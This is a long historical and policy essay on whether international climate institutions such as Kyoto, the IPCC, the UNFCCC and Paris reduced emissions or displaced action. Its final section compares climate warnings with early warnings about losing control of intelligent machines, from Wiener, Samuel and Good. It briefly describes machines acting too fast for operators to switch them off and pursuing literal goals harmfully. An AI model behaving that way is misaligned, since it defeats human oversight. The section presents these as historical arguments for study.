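Compliance with the Kyoto Protocol makes the record look much better than it was. Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part met their obligations, nine of them by using credits from elsewhere. As a group they beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But most targets were set relative to 1990 emissions, and much of the industry in Russia and its neighbours collapsed soon after 1990, years before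 anyone signed the Protocol. Those countries' emissions were already below their targets when the targets were set.

Many treaties, like Kyoto, have had effects that are small or hard to find. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties on a wide range of subjects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception. In other fields, including the environment, a means of enforcement was the only design choice it found that might make a treaty more effective. The Montreal Protocol, which banned trade with non-members, fits this pattern. So does Kyoto, which Canada left without penalty when it was going to miss its target.

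Still, an average over 224 studies can hide differences between treaties. Governments often sign treaties that require only what they already intend to do, and such a treaty will show no effect even if everyone complies. The review is a good reason not to assume that a climate treaty works, but it cannot show that a given treaty failed.

### How the forecasts of warming have changed

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is harder to test than Kyoto because nearly every country joined. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) instead compares forecasts. Its annual *Emissions Gap Report* estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 under current policies, and how much if governments also carry out their pledges. The 2025 report said that projected warming was between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement and had fallen since.

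| UNEP report | Under current policies | If governments carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025 and attributes 0.1°C of the improvement between them to a change of method rather than to government action. The 2026 outlook for pledges is worse because the United States has left the Paris Agreement and researchers have revised past emissions upwards, according to a report co-author in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). If governments also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

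Small changes in these forecasts mean little. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a United Nations estimate of 2.6°C of warming under current policies, and a month later UNEP's figure was 2.8°C. The gap between policies and pledges also appears to have narrowed in 2026, but mostly because UNEP no longer counts an American pledge and so leaves any American shortfall out of the gap.

Over the whole decade the change is larger than this noise, though perhaps not by much. Predicted warming fell from 3 or 3.5°C to 2.8°C, a drop of between 0.2 and 0.7°C, or about 7 to 20 per cent. This is a generous measure of how far governments heeded the warnings, since it counts every improvement as their doing, including cheaper technology and better data. But each extra degree tends to do more damage than the one before, so avoiding the last half degree may prevent a disproportionate share of the harm.

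Governments' pledges are also too small to meet their own goal. UNEP's new scenario for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary. Carrying out every current pledge would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

### Policy, technology and institutions

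Cheap solar power is the most popular alternative to policy as an explanation for the better outlook. Simon Stiell, the head of the United Nations climate secretariat, says in Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) that solar power has grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago. If panels are now cheaper than coal, people will buy them whether or not they care about the climate, and UNEP's forecast will improve even if no government heeds the warnings.

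But governments helped to make the panels cheap. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak et al., 2018) attributes roughly 60 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. The larger market gave manufacturers reason to build bigger factories and improve their methods. Germany and a few other countries paid much of the early cost, partly out of concern about the climate and partly because of opposition to nuclear power and hopes for a new industry.

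An unknown but probably large share of the emissions cuts achieved by cheap technology is therefore a delayed effect of national policy. The effect is worldwide, reaching even countries that never passed a climate law, so comparisons between countries largely miss it. This is the best reason to think that the usual estimates understate what the climate warnings led to. However, adding the emissions avoided through technology to those avoided through policy would count many of the same tonnes twice.

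The national figures also don't separate out the contribution of international institutions. In *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, Sam Fankhauser, Caterina Gennaioli and Murray Collins (2016) studied the climate laws of 66 countries and other jurisdictions. They found that governments were more likely to pass a climate law when others had passed similar ones. The Kyoto Protocol made a difference only to countries with obligations under it, and countries that hosted a climate summit tended to pass more laws afterwards. International institutions may therefore reduce emissions by prompting laws, in which case some of the 5.9 billion tonnes is due to them. Nobody has shown how much, and governments also copy one another's laws without a treaty.

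No comparable estimate exists for the IPCC itself. Making one would require knowing what the negotiators of 1992, and every legislature since, would have done if they had only had reports from national academies. They might have done nearly as much, since Charney's report and the Villach meeting had already set out the main conclusions. Or many governments might have continued to distrust foreign scientists, as Bolin feared.

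The Paris Agreement has more definite supporters, including Bill Hare, head of the policy institute Climate Analytics, who credits it in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* with having "helped steer countries’ policies and public expectations". He may well be right, but solar power also became cheap during the same ten years, and the latest round of pledges, the part of the process most clearly due to the agreement, has hardly changed the forecast. The American withdrawal is a weak test of the value of membership, because the government that left was also dismantling climate policies at home and would probably have done so as a member.

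## Institutions that take the place of action

Some critics suspect that institutions such as the IPCC and the climate treaties have raised emissions instead of lowering them. They reason that founding an institution relieves the pressure that voters, scientists and other governments put on a government to deal with a danger. A minister who faces demands for a carbon tax can answer that an international conference will discuss the matter next year. If the conference achieves nothing, the minister has avoided a tax that parliament might otherwise have passed.

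### Dimitrov's empty institutions

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, developed this argument in a 2020 article. He defined an empty institution as an international body that governments deliberately design not to deliver policy. Its mandate gives it no power to make or carry out policy, but it can still have a secretariat, a budget and a yearly meeting at which delegates work hard. He gave three cases.

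The first is the United Nations Forum on Forests. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at Rio in 1992 and again in later talks. Instead of giving up, they created the Forum, which Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, calls "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". In his view, governments feel obliged to deal with global environmental problems together, even when they do not want a common policy. The Forum still meets, and in May 2026 its secretariat told delegates that progress was too slow to reach the world's forest goals by 2030, according to the *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* by IISD, a Canadian institute that covers United Nations talks.

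The Commission on Sustainable Development also came out of the Rio meeting, where governments adopted a very long programme on environment and development. They asked the Commission to follow the programme's progress. It could review progress and make recommendations, but not oblige anyone to act. In 2013 governments replaced it with another forum.

Dimitrov's remaining case, the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, is an agreement rather than an organisation, but political scientists count both as institutions. Governments had hoped to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first targets. When the talks failed, a group of leaders wrote a short text in the last hours, and the conference only "took note" of it. The text mentioned a limit of 2°C and invited countries to list their own targets, which they had no legal duty to meet.

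According to Dimitrov, empty institutions are useful to governments in two ways. They hide failed negotiations by giving leaders something to announce at home, and they take the place of real policy, sometimes for decades. He explained on the Ecopolitics Podcast that governments can answer later demands with "We don't need anything else", because they have already set something up.

The Copenhagen case is open to dispute. Governments formally adopted most of the Accord a year later, and the Paris Agreement uses the same system of self-chosen pledges. Anyone who thinks the Paris pledges have done some good will see the Accord as a clumsy early version of them.

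An institution that does real work can also fall short. *Environmental treaties are paralysed* (Kim and Bridgewater, 2025) describes "institutional paralysis", in which a body stays active but cannot achieve its aims, often because the problem has grown beyond its powers or funding.

| Type | What most founders wanted | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No common policy | The body made none | Forum on Forests |
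| Weak | Some policy | The policy was too small | Montreal Protocol as agreed in 1987 |
| Failed | A policy that worked | The body used its powers badly | International Whaling Commission, which for years set catch limits so high that whale stocks collapsed |
| Paralysed | A policy for the problem as they then saw it | The problem outgrew the body | UNFCCC, according to Kim and Bridgewater |

The type of institution affects how it can be fixed. Governments could strengthen the Montreal Protocol because most of them wanted it to work. Anyone who tries to strengthen an empty institution will face opposition from the governments that wanted it empty.

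### What the argument has to prove

The claim that institutions take the place of action has three premises:

1. Governments are under pressure to act on a danger.
2. Founding an institution relieves some of that pressure.
3. The institution leads to less action than the lost pressure would have produced.

If all three are true, the institution increases the danger. This holds whatever its founders intended, because a body founded in good faith can still make people complacent. A critic who calls the body empty must also show that governments meant it to deliver nothing.

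The third premise is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what people would have done without the institution. Suppose a new panel gives one parliament an excuse to drop a carbon tax, but its reports persuade two similar parliaments to pass one. The panel has relieved some pressure, but emissions are still lower than they would have been without it. Critics therefore don't prove their case by finding an example of such an excuse.

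A weak agreement proves little about whether governments intended an institution to take the place of action. When nearly 200 governments must all consent, they will often produce a weak agreement even if most of them want a stronger one. Drafts are more useful evidence, especially if they show who removed a clause that would have given the institution real powers. Other useful evidence includes delegates' instructions, interviews with negotiators, and later speeches in which a government cites the institution as its reason for doing no more. Founders can also differ in their intentions, as American officials did over the IPCC.

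### Whether the IPCC can be blamed

The IPCC has no power over emissions, but it isn't empty by Dimitrov's definition, because governments asked it to assess research and it has done so six times. In *A Model at its Limits*, a study based on interviews with nine IPCC contributors, Bremer and Wagner (2025) write that the panel "cannot carry the blame for lack of climate action". O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) explain in *Inside the IPCC* that the panel's reports must avoid prescribing policies, even when they assess solutions.

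The panel's 1990 assessment, quoted in an article in The Conversation, stated that emissions of the long-lived gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent to hold their concentrations steady. The panel left governments to decide whether to make that cut.

It is fairer to criticise the panel for how it does its own job. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) criticises the computer models behind many of the emission scenarios in the panel's reports. Research groups outside the panel build these models, which typically calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit. Since the fourth assessment, in 2007, the scenarios have relied heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The usual methods are planting forests and burning crops for energy while burying the gas. Nobody had burned crops and buried the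 gas on a commercial scale when the paper was written.

The models favour later removal partly because they count future costs at less than their full value. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, which is common in such models, spending $100 in fifty years' time counts as

$100 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $9

today. A model will therefore choose to remove a tonne for $100 in fifty years rather than pay $20 to avoid emitting it now. A government can then point to a scenario in an IPCC report in which the world meets its target, and put off most of the work.

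This is the most specific way the panel's reports might reduce the pressure to act. But Stoddard and colleagues concede that researchers dispute whether the prospect of removal has delayed real policies, even though the models clearly delay cuts when removal is available. Some modellers have also produced scenarios that use less energy or leave out burning crops. If the panel has given governments an excuse here, improving its assessments would be a more obvious remedy than ending them.

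### The climate treaty and its conferences

The charge is easier to make against the UNFCCC, because its purpose is to make policy. Its members committed to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and they have met almost every year since 1995. An essay in The Cairo Review (2023) applies Dimitrov's term to these conferences, which its author thinks have "woefully failed" for nearly thirty years. The author calls an agreement empty if it lacks substantial, binding commitments. This leaves out Dimitrov's requirement that the emptiness be deliberate, so it doesn't distinguish empty agreements from weak ones.

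By Dimitrov's stricter definition, the UNFCCC is a weak institution. Its conferences can adopt further treaties, and the 1997 conference in Kyoto set binding targets. Stoddard and colleagues, who are severe critics of climate policy, credit the treaty system with establishing regular reporting of emissions and winning at least verbal acceptance of the temperature limits. They also cite research that found countries passed more climate laws after events such as the Copenhagen conference and the adoption of the Paris Agreement. If the conferences mainly relieved pressure, fewer laws should have followed them. But public concern could have caused both the big conferences and the laws, so this is only modest evidence in the conferences' favour.

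There is better evidence that some members wanted the treaty to be weak. The United States opposed mandatory targets in 1992. At the first conference, in 1995, oil exporters helped block a rule that would have allowed important decisions to be made by majority vote. Members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few countries can hold up the rest. This is close to what Dimitrov means by deliberate design, although only a minority of members intended it.

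Researchers disagree about how much the consensus rule explains. Kim and Bridgewater think it is a large part of the problem in all environmental talks because it limits agreements to the least that everyone will accept. They cite the negotiations on plastic pollution that collapsed in Geneva in August 2025 without a draft treaty. They suggest that governments could vote instead, or make more agreements in smaller groups. Stoddard and colleagues accept that the rule matters but think design faults have mattered less than deliberate political strategy, unequal power and a lack of leadership. Stoddard and colleagues are probably right about the largest emitters. A majority of countries could outvote Saudi Arabia, but they could not make it pump less oil. Voting would be more useful to countries that want to act together without waiting for the others.

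### Nine explanations for rising emissions

Even a useless conference takes the place of action only if somebody would otherwise have acted. Whether anyone would have depends on why emissions kept rising. Stoddard and 22 colleagues reviewed nine explanations for the rise.

| Explanation | How it could keep emissions high |
|---|---|
| International governance | Rich countries cut too little and broke promises of money, so poorer ones had little reason to trust them |
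| Fossil fuel interests | Companies and their allies attacked the science, then lobbied to weaken policies |
| Geopolitics and armed forces | States compete for control of oil and gas, and military operations burn a great deal of fuel |
| Economics | Analysts weighed irreversible damage against lost consumption, and carbon markets accepted doubtful credits |
| Modelling | Scenarios relied on removing carbon dioxide later |
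| Energy supply | New sources of energy added to the old ones instead of replacing them |
| Inequality | The richest tenth of people may have caused half of all emissions since 1990 |
| High-carbon lifestyles | Policies left habits such as frequent flying largely alone |
| Limited imagination | Few people can picture a good life without fossil fuels and economic growth |

The explanations overlap. For example, Stoddard and colleagues argue that by failing to lead, rich countries also strengthened the companies and officials in developing countries who wanted to carry on as before. Inequality makes the problem of lifestyles look more manageable. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that global emissions would fall by 30 per cent if the top tenth of emitters cut theirs to the European Union average.

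They conclude that power is common to all nine. They mean the power of states, armies and companies, but also the power of economists and modellers to decide which policies seem realistic. They admit that a focus on power is not new. The idea is also so broad that it would fit almost any political failure. The lead authors preferred contributors who could criticise orthodox thinking, which made a finding of this kind more likely. They did not estimate how much each explanation contributed. A more ordinary account would give more weight to how useful cheap coal and oil were to countries that were becoming richer, which the review mentions only briefly.

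*Exploring the rise of emissions in the shadow of global climate negotiations* (Björkman, 2021), a university press release, quotes Stoddard as saying that deadlocks in climate negotiations generally came from geopolitical considerations "decided long before the negotiations take place". As examples, the review reports that the United States has for years tried to remove the distinction between the duties of rich and poor countries, even under presidents who favoured climate policy, and that fossil fuel exporters have stalled talks and resisted any mention of those fuels as the main cause.

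If governments settle these positions at home, the conferences cannot be the main reason for the deadlock. Abolishing them would leave governments with the same interests and fewer occasions to explain their positions. The finding weakens the idea that the conferences displaced action that was otherwise likely. It fits better with Dimitrov's idea that they hide failure, since a closing declaration can make a deadlock look like progress. Stoddard thinks there is "definitely value" in the talks, but that change must also come from within societies.

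### The call to stop the assessments

Critics have accused scientists of helping governments delay by supplying them with ever more research. Johnson's advisers asked for decades of measurements, and Reagan's officials treated disagreement between reports as a reason to wait. In *The tragedy of climate change science*, Glavovic, Smith and White (2021) took this complaint further and proposed that climate scientists stop work.

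Glavovic, White and Smith (2022) argue in *Scientists call for a moratorium on climate change research* that science and society have an unwritten contract, under which the public pays for research and expects to benefit from it. They write that governments already agree the science is settled but have failed to act at the pace required, so more evidence will not help. They point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments took radical measures based on research that was still new.

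Glavovic and colleagues considered three options for scientists: to keep collecting evidence and hope for the best, to put more effort into social science and campaigning, or to halt climate research and further IPCC assessments until governments acted in good faith. They saw no evidence that the second option would bring about the necessary change, and they thought the first equally hopeless. They called the third the least palatable but the most likely to work, because it would expose the broken contract and then force governments to renegotiate it.

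The proposal caused a furore, according to Bremer and Wagner. Some critics replied that the contract was not broken and that scientists and governments were renegotiating it, as they always do. These critics also said the IPCC needed to make more use of the social sciences and humanities. Bremer and Wagner think it would be "a stretch" to treat the dispute as proof of a general crisis in the panel, although some of the senior authors they interviewed had similar worries. Their sample was small and mostly senior men from Europe, and physical scientists were the largest group.

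A more practical objection is that a strike works only if the employer needs the work. The governments that would miss climate research most are those already trying to use it, while a government that wants to burn more coal would be glad to see it stop. Farmers and city engineers would lose information about droughts and floods that they need whatever happens to emissions. Scientists also use monitoring to catch cheating and mistakes, as when they found unreported emissions of a banned CFC.

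The pandemic is not a very good comparison either. A government that ignored the virus could expect full hospitals within weeks, whereas most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes decades later and is spread over the whole world. Glavovic and his co-authors are right that governments can act before scientists are certain, but that doesn't mean withholding research would make them act.

Research delays policy when a government insists on waiting for the results. But from 1990 on, governments negotiated the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement while research continued. According to Stoddard and colleagues, opponents of climate policy now deny the science less often, and more often promote gas as a temporary fuel or promise future technology. Ending the assessments would not take away these newer arguments.

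A narrower reform would meet part of the complaint. In the article in The Conversation, a contributor to six IPCC reports over 25 years proposes replacing the working group on cutting emissions with one on changing human behaviour. He thinks the existing group has done its job, because the main solutions have changed little since 1990. He would keep the assessments of climate science and have the group on adaptation report every two years. Solar panels have become much cheaper since 1990, so the advice on solutions may be less settled than he suggests, but he has identified work the panel could stop repeating while still keeping governments informed.

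### What a shared set of facts is worth

The panel's defenders need not claim that it solved the problem. O'Reilly and colleagues, who attended twelve meetings of IPCC authors and conducted more than 200 interviews, describe the reports as "a necessary, if not sufficient, baseline" for agreements to lower emissions. Virtually every government adopts the same account of the science. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, and sometimes make it less clear, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it when treaty talks begin.

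This is an advantage over the conflicting national reports of the early 1980s. For Bremer and Wagner, the agreement among governments is arguably a greater achievement than the reports. They also argue that by the fifth assessment, in 2014, the evidence left little room for denial, and that the assessment triggered the Paris Agreement. It was only one cause among several, but it is hard to imagine nearly 200 governments adopting a temperature limit while they still disagreed about whether people were warming the planet.

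The panel also kept the subject before governments. Public interest in the climate has come and gone with recessions, wars and hot summers, but every six years or so officials from most countries have had to approve a new account of the danger. The author in The Conversation, himself a contributor to the panel, argues that the effects of climate change would have been worse without this work, though he offers no estimate and has some interest in thinking so. Still, O'Reilly and colleagues describe the panel's budget as small, and its authors work without pay. If its reports prompted even a few of the national laws that have lowered emissions, they would have been worth far more than they cost.

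Calling the IPCC necessary may still be an overstatement. Governments agreed to limit CFCs without an intergovernmental panel, and some would have passed climate laws on the advice of their own scientists. Governments that distrusted foreign experts probably needed the panel most. Their need also answers much of the complaint that the IPCC took the place of action, because a body that makes the facts harder to dispute removes an excuse for inaction, even if governments soon find others.

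The defence is weaker for assessments of institutions that already know they are failing. Kim and Bridgewater want governments to create a new expert body to judge whether environmental treaties work and recommend closing those that don't. Yet in the same article they complain that governments make poor use of the dozens of global assessments they already have. To avoid this, they would require treaty members to follow each recommendation or formally explain why they will not, but governments that dislike being judged would first have to agree to this.

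### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave both the IPCC and the UNFCCC. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (The White House, 2026), covers 66 bodies he considers contrary to American interests. IISD counts 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others, and reports that departments were to take immediate steps to withdraw. According to Carbon Brief, withdrawal from the United Nations bodies means the government stops taking part in or funding them.

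The order has different consequences for the two climate bodies. Countries take part in the IPCC without signing a treaty, so the United States can leave by staying away and not paying. A later president could send delegates back just as easily. American scientists can still contribute, because organisations other than governments may nominate authors.

A country must give a year's notice to leave the UNFCCC, so the United States remains a party until January 2027 at the earliest. It would be the first country to leave, according to Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate biodiversity and energy bodies*. The Senate approved the treaty in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president can withdraw from it alone and whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

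The theory of empty institutions does not easily explain the withdrawal. A government that opposes climate policy should want to keep a body that relieves pressure and imposes little burden. Trump's administration may have decided that it no longer needed an excuse, since it was openly dismantling climate policies at home. It may also have thought that membership imposed real burdens, such as payments, reporting duties and criticism from other members. If so, the treaty was doing more than critics of the conferences acknowledge.

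The order also shows how weakly the UNFCCC binds its members. The treaty has lasted through more than thirty years of disappointment, but so far its members have stayed by choice. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would risk losing trade in the chemicals the protocol controls. The United States will lose its seat in the climate negotiations, but the UNFCCC doesn't allow the other members to impose any further penalty.

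## Whether the contrast with machine intelligence is a product of hindsight

No government had a body to deal with the danger of losing control of intelligent machines until 2023, so the third premise of the usual contrast is true. Recent writers tend to treat this gap as neglect. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), from a book edited by Wayne Holmes and Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, calls Wiener's caution of 1960 "largely disregarded". The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) similarly says that early talk of the risks stayed mostly theoretical and that researchers paid little attention to it. These writers know how capable AI has become, but whether the gap was neglect depends on what a careful official could have known in 1960 or 1975, and on whether that official had better grounds for listening to Revelle than to Wiener.

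### Wiener's article and Samuel's reply

Wiener had no trouble finding an audience. He lectured on the dangers of automation at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the association's journal, *Science*, published a version in May 1960.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew on a program that learned to play checkers. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that programmers of such machines would lose track of many of the steps in the machines' decisions.

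Wiener expected the same trouble, with worse consequences than a lost game of checkers, from machines that ran factories or helped to fight wars. They would act faster than people could understand them, so people might not know when to switch them off. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. The machine would also follow its instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Similarly, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock, and a machine trained on war games could win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

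This is a clearer warning than Revelle and Suess's paper. Wiener named serious harms and told people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. But he made no request of officials, and he ended by urging people to imagine where their new powers might lead, which was not something a government department could fund.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. This is a good answer to someone who thinks machines have a will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on that, since the genies in his stories are dangerous for doing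 exactly what people ask.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine Fortune, reported a better argument from Samuel. He held that people need a deeper understanding to teach a machine to do something intelligent than to do it themselves, so their control would grow along with the machine's abilities. His own program was an awkward example because it regularly beat him, but he attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed. He accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

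A reader in the early 1960s had no easy way to choose between Samuel and Wiener. Samuel had built a learning machine and Wiener had not, but Samuel also worked for a company that sold computers. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel assured social scientists that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Ångström had once seemed to refute Arrhenius with similar authority, until better instruments showed that Ångström was wrong about infrared, but no instrument could settle the dispute about machines. Little that computers had done by 1981 proved Samuel wrong, and he never changed his mind. In comments that year on an older paper of Wiener's, he described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981).

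The press was more interested in Wiener than AI researchers were. In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report published an interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, and mentioned that he had recently received the National Medal of Science at the White House. When the interviewer asked whether machines might someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger if people were lazy enough to leave their decisions to machines. That October, Burck listed three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would outwit people, and that people would hand over moral and social decisions to them. He took the last one seriously but thought that "the very fact that the warnings have been given" made people unlikely to overlook them, although the history of asbestos was already evidence against that.

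### Good's first readers

Good's article had a smaller audience. He based it on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of engineers in January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The section on ultraintelligent machines takes up about four of the more than fifty pages in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), and most of the rest is about how a brain or a machine could store meaning. Later readers have taken a small part of the text to represent the whole, as they did with the seawater paragraph in Revelle and Suess's paper. The article also opens with a line in favour of building the machine, which comes before the warning.

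Good was more explicit in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970). He expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. His article appeared in the first issue of an environmental studies journal, where few computer scientists would have looked. *History of AI Risk Thought* reports that he hoped people would discuss the matter thoroughly within ten years, and that they did not. Of the early warnings about machines, his proposal came closest to the request for a task force made at Villach, but that request came from a whole meeting of experts.

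The film director Stanley Kubrick was an early admirer and consulted Good on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. It was not until 1993 that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

### The automation commission

Congress did create a commission in these years to deal with a warning about machines, but the warning concerned jobs. Journalists and policymakers were widely discussing automation at the time, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. On 9 March 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a national commission on it. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Johnson, 1964), he wrote of lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". Later that month, a group of intellectuals sent him *The Triple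 Revolution*, a memorandum in which they argued that automation would break the link between work and income. More than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed the memorandum within about a year, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. Congress created the commission on 19 August in *Public Law 88-444* (1964).

The commission was a far larger effort than the 1965 carbon dioxide appendix, which five scientists wrote. According to the New York Review of Books, it had 24 researchers on staff and an advisory committee that included the secretaries of defense and labor, and it produced 1,787 pages of appendices. Anyone comparing the two in 1966 would have concluded that Johnson's government took machines more seriously than the climate.

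The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected most of the alarm about automation in its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand, and argued that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for work. Economists had been divided for years over whether to blame demand or automation, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Events favoured the demand explanation. Unemployment fell from about 5.0 per cent when Johnson signed the law creating the commission to 3.8 per cent when it reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014).

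The commission still recommended public jobs for people who could not find work, a minimum family income, two years of free education after high school, a computerised national service to match people to jobs, and help for workers who had to move. Congress did not adopt the most expensive of these as the commission had framed them. President Nixon's later plan for a minimum family income passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Congress paid for temporary public jobs in 1971, but mainly because of a recession. Federal officials did begin building computerised lists of vacancies in the late 1960s. In 1962, before the commission existed, Congress had already passed a law to retrain workers displaced by machines.

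The warning about jobs therefore led to attention, study and a temporary institution. The government took little action, but this was reasonable and not neglect, because the experts who examined the warning found most of it mistaken. Twenty years later, the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* again found that technology would not significantly raise total unemployment.

The episode may have made it harder to raise the question of control. Ludwig (1966) complained that people who questioned automation were called naive and gullible, and quoted the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's remark that they were engaged in "a competition in ominousness". Wiener had warned about both jobs and control, so a reader who saw unemployment fall had some reason to discount his warning about control.

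It also suggests why the loss of control never got its own commission. Officials published the unemployment rate every month, and unions could speak for people who had lost their jobs. Computer files on private citizens were a similar case. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) describes the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker asking in 1968 how individuals could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". Like Wiener in 1950, he was thinking of people using machines to control others. Sweden passed a data protection law in 1973, and the United States passed its Privacy Act the next year. Governments responded to warnings about computers when someone could point to the people affected, but nobody could point to anyone an ultraintelligent machine had harmed.

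### The two warnings in 1960, 1975 and 1988

The table compares only the warning about carbon dioxide with the warning that people might lose control of machines, and leaves out jobs and privacy.

| Year | Level | Carbon dioxide | Loss of control of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Attention | Press stories, testimony to Congress | Wiener's books, his article and Samuel's reply |
| 1960 | Study | Two years of Keeling's measurements | None |
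| 1960 | Institution, action, effect | None | None |
| 1975 | Attention | Growing among scientists, some of whom feared cooling instead | A few writers and film-makers |
| 1975 | Study | 17 years of measurements, computer models, official reports | A few essays, no research programme |
| 1975 | Institution, action, effect | None specific to the danger | None |
| 1988 | Attention | Heads of government, front pages | A few specialists, much science fiction |
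| 1988 | Study | Charney's report, the Villach meeting, government programmes | A few papers, no official review |
| 1988 | Institution | The IPCC, national research offices | None |
| 1988 | Action, effect | Almost none because of the warning | None |

In 1960 the only real difference between the climate warning and the warning about machine intelligence was Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide. Both warnings came from respected scientists whose colleagues disagreed with them, and neither had led a government to do anything about the danger. By 1975 the climate warning was well ahead, but only in how much scientists had studied it. By 1988 it also had an institution, the IPCC, but neither warning had produced much action.

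Climate research in 1975 was also less conclusive than it looks now. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck (2008) searched scientific journals for papers published between 1965 and 1979 on how the climate was likely to change. Of the 71 they found, 44 pointed to warming, 7 to cooling, and 20 to neither. Their count refutes the popular belief they set out to test, that scientists in the 1970s expected an ice age, since warming papers outnumbered cooling papers by more than six to one. But 27 of the 71, or 38 per cent, did not support warming. The survey also includes papers published after 1975, and the three had to classify each paper already knowing that the climate had warmed.

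Official opinion was more cautious than the journals. In *Understanding Climatic Change* (1975), a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could predict the climate without better understanding how it worked. The world was no warmer in 1975 than in 1940. An official who read all this at the time could reasonably have thought warming likely, but would have been wrong to call it settled.

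### How hindsight sharpens the contrast

Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested for hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave students short accounts of events they did not know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some students nothing about the result, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened. Students who were told nothing put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. Other students were told a result but asked to answer as if they had not heard it, and they still overestimated how likely that outcome had been.

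Hindsight bias affects both histories. People who know that the world has warmed read Revelle's "experiment" sentence as an alarm, and people who have used modern AI read Wiener as a prophet. Both groups then wonder how anyone could have missed the danger. Fischhoff's students judged short passages about unfamiliar wars, so his percentages are a poor guide to how far the bias misleads a historian who has many documents to work from. But his last result is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have set the outcome aside. Evidence from the time, such as Samuel's reply and Plass's complaint about Revelle, protects against the bias better than trying to ignore the outcome.

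Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. A modern list of early warnings about machines, such as the one in *TASRA* (2023), typically names Turing, Wiener and Good. It leaves out *The Triple Revolution*, which was largely wrong but was the machine warning an American newspaper reader was most likely to have seen in 1964. Lists of early climate warnings likewise leave out the scientists who expected cooling. A government in the 1960s had to deal with all the warnings, including the mistaken ones that later lists omit.

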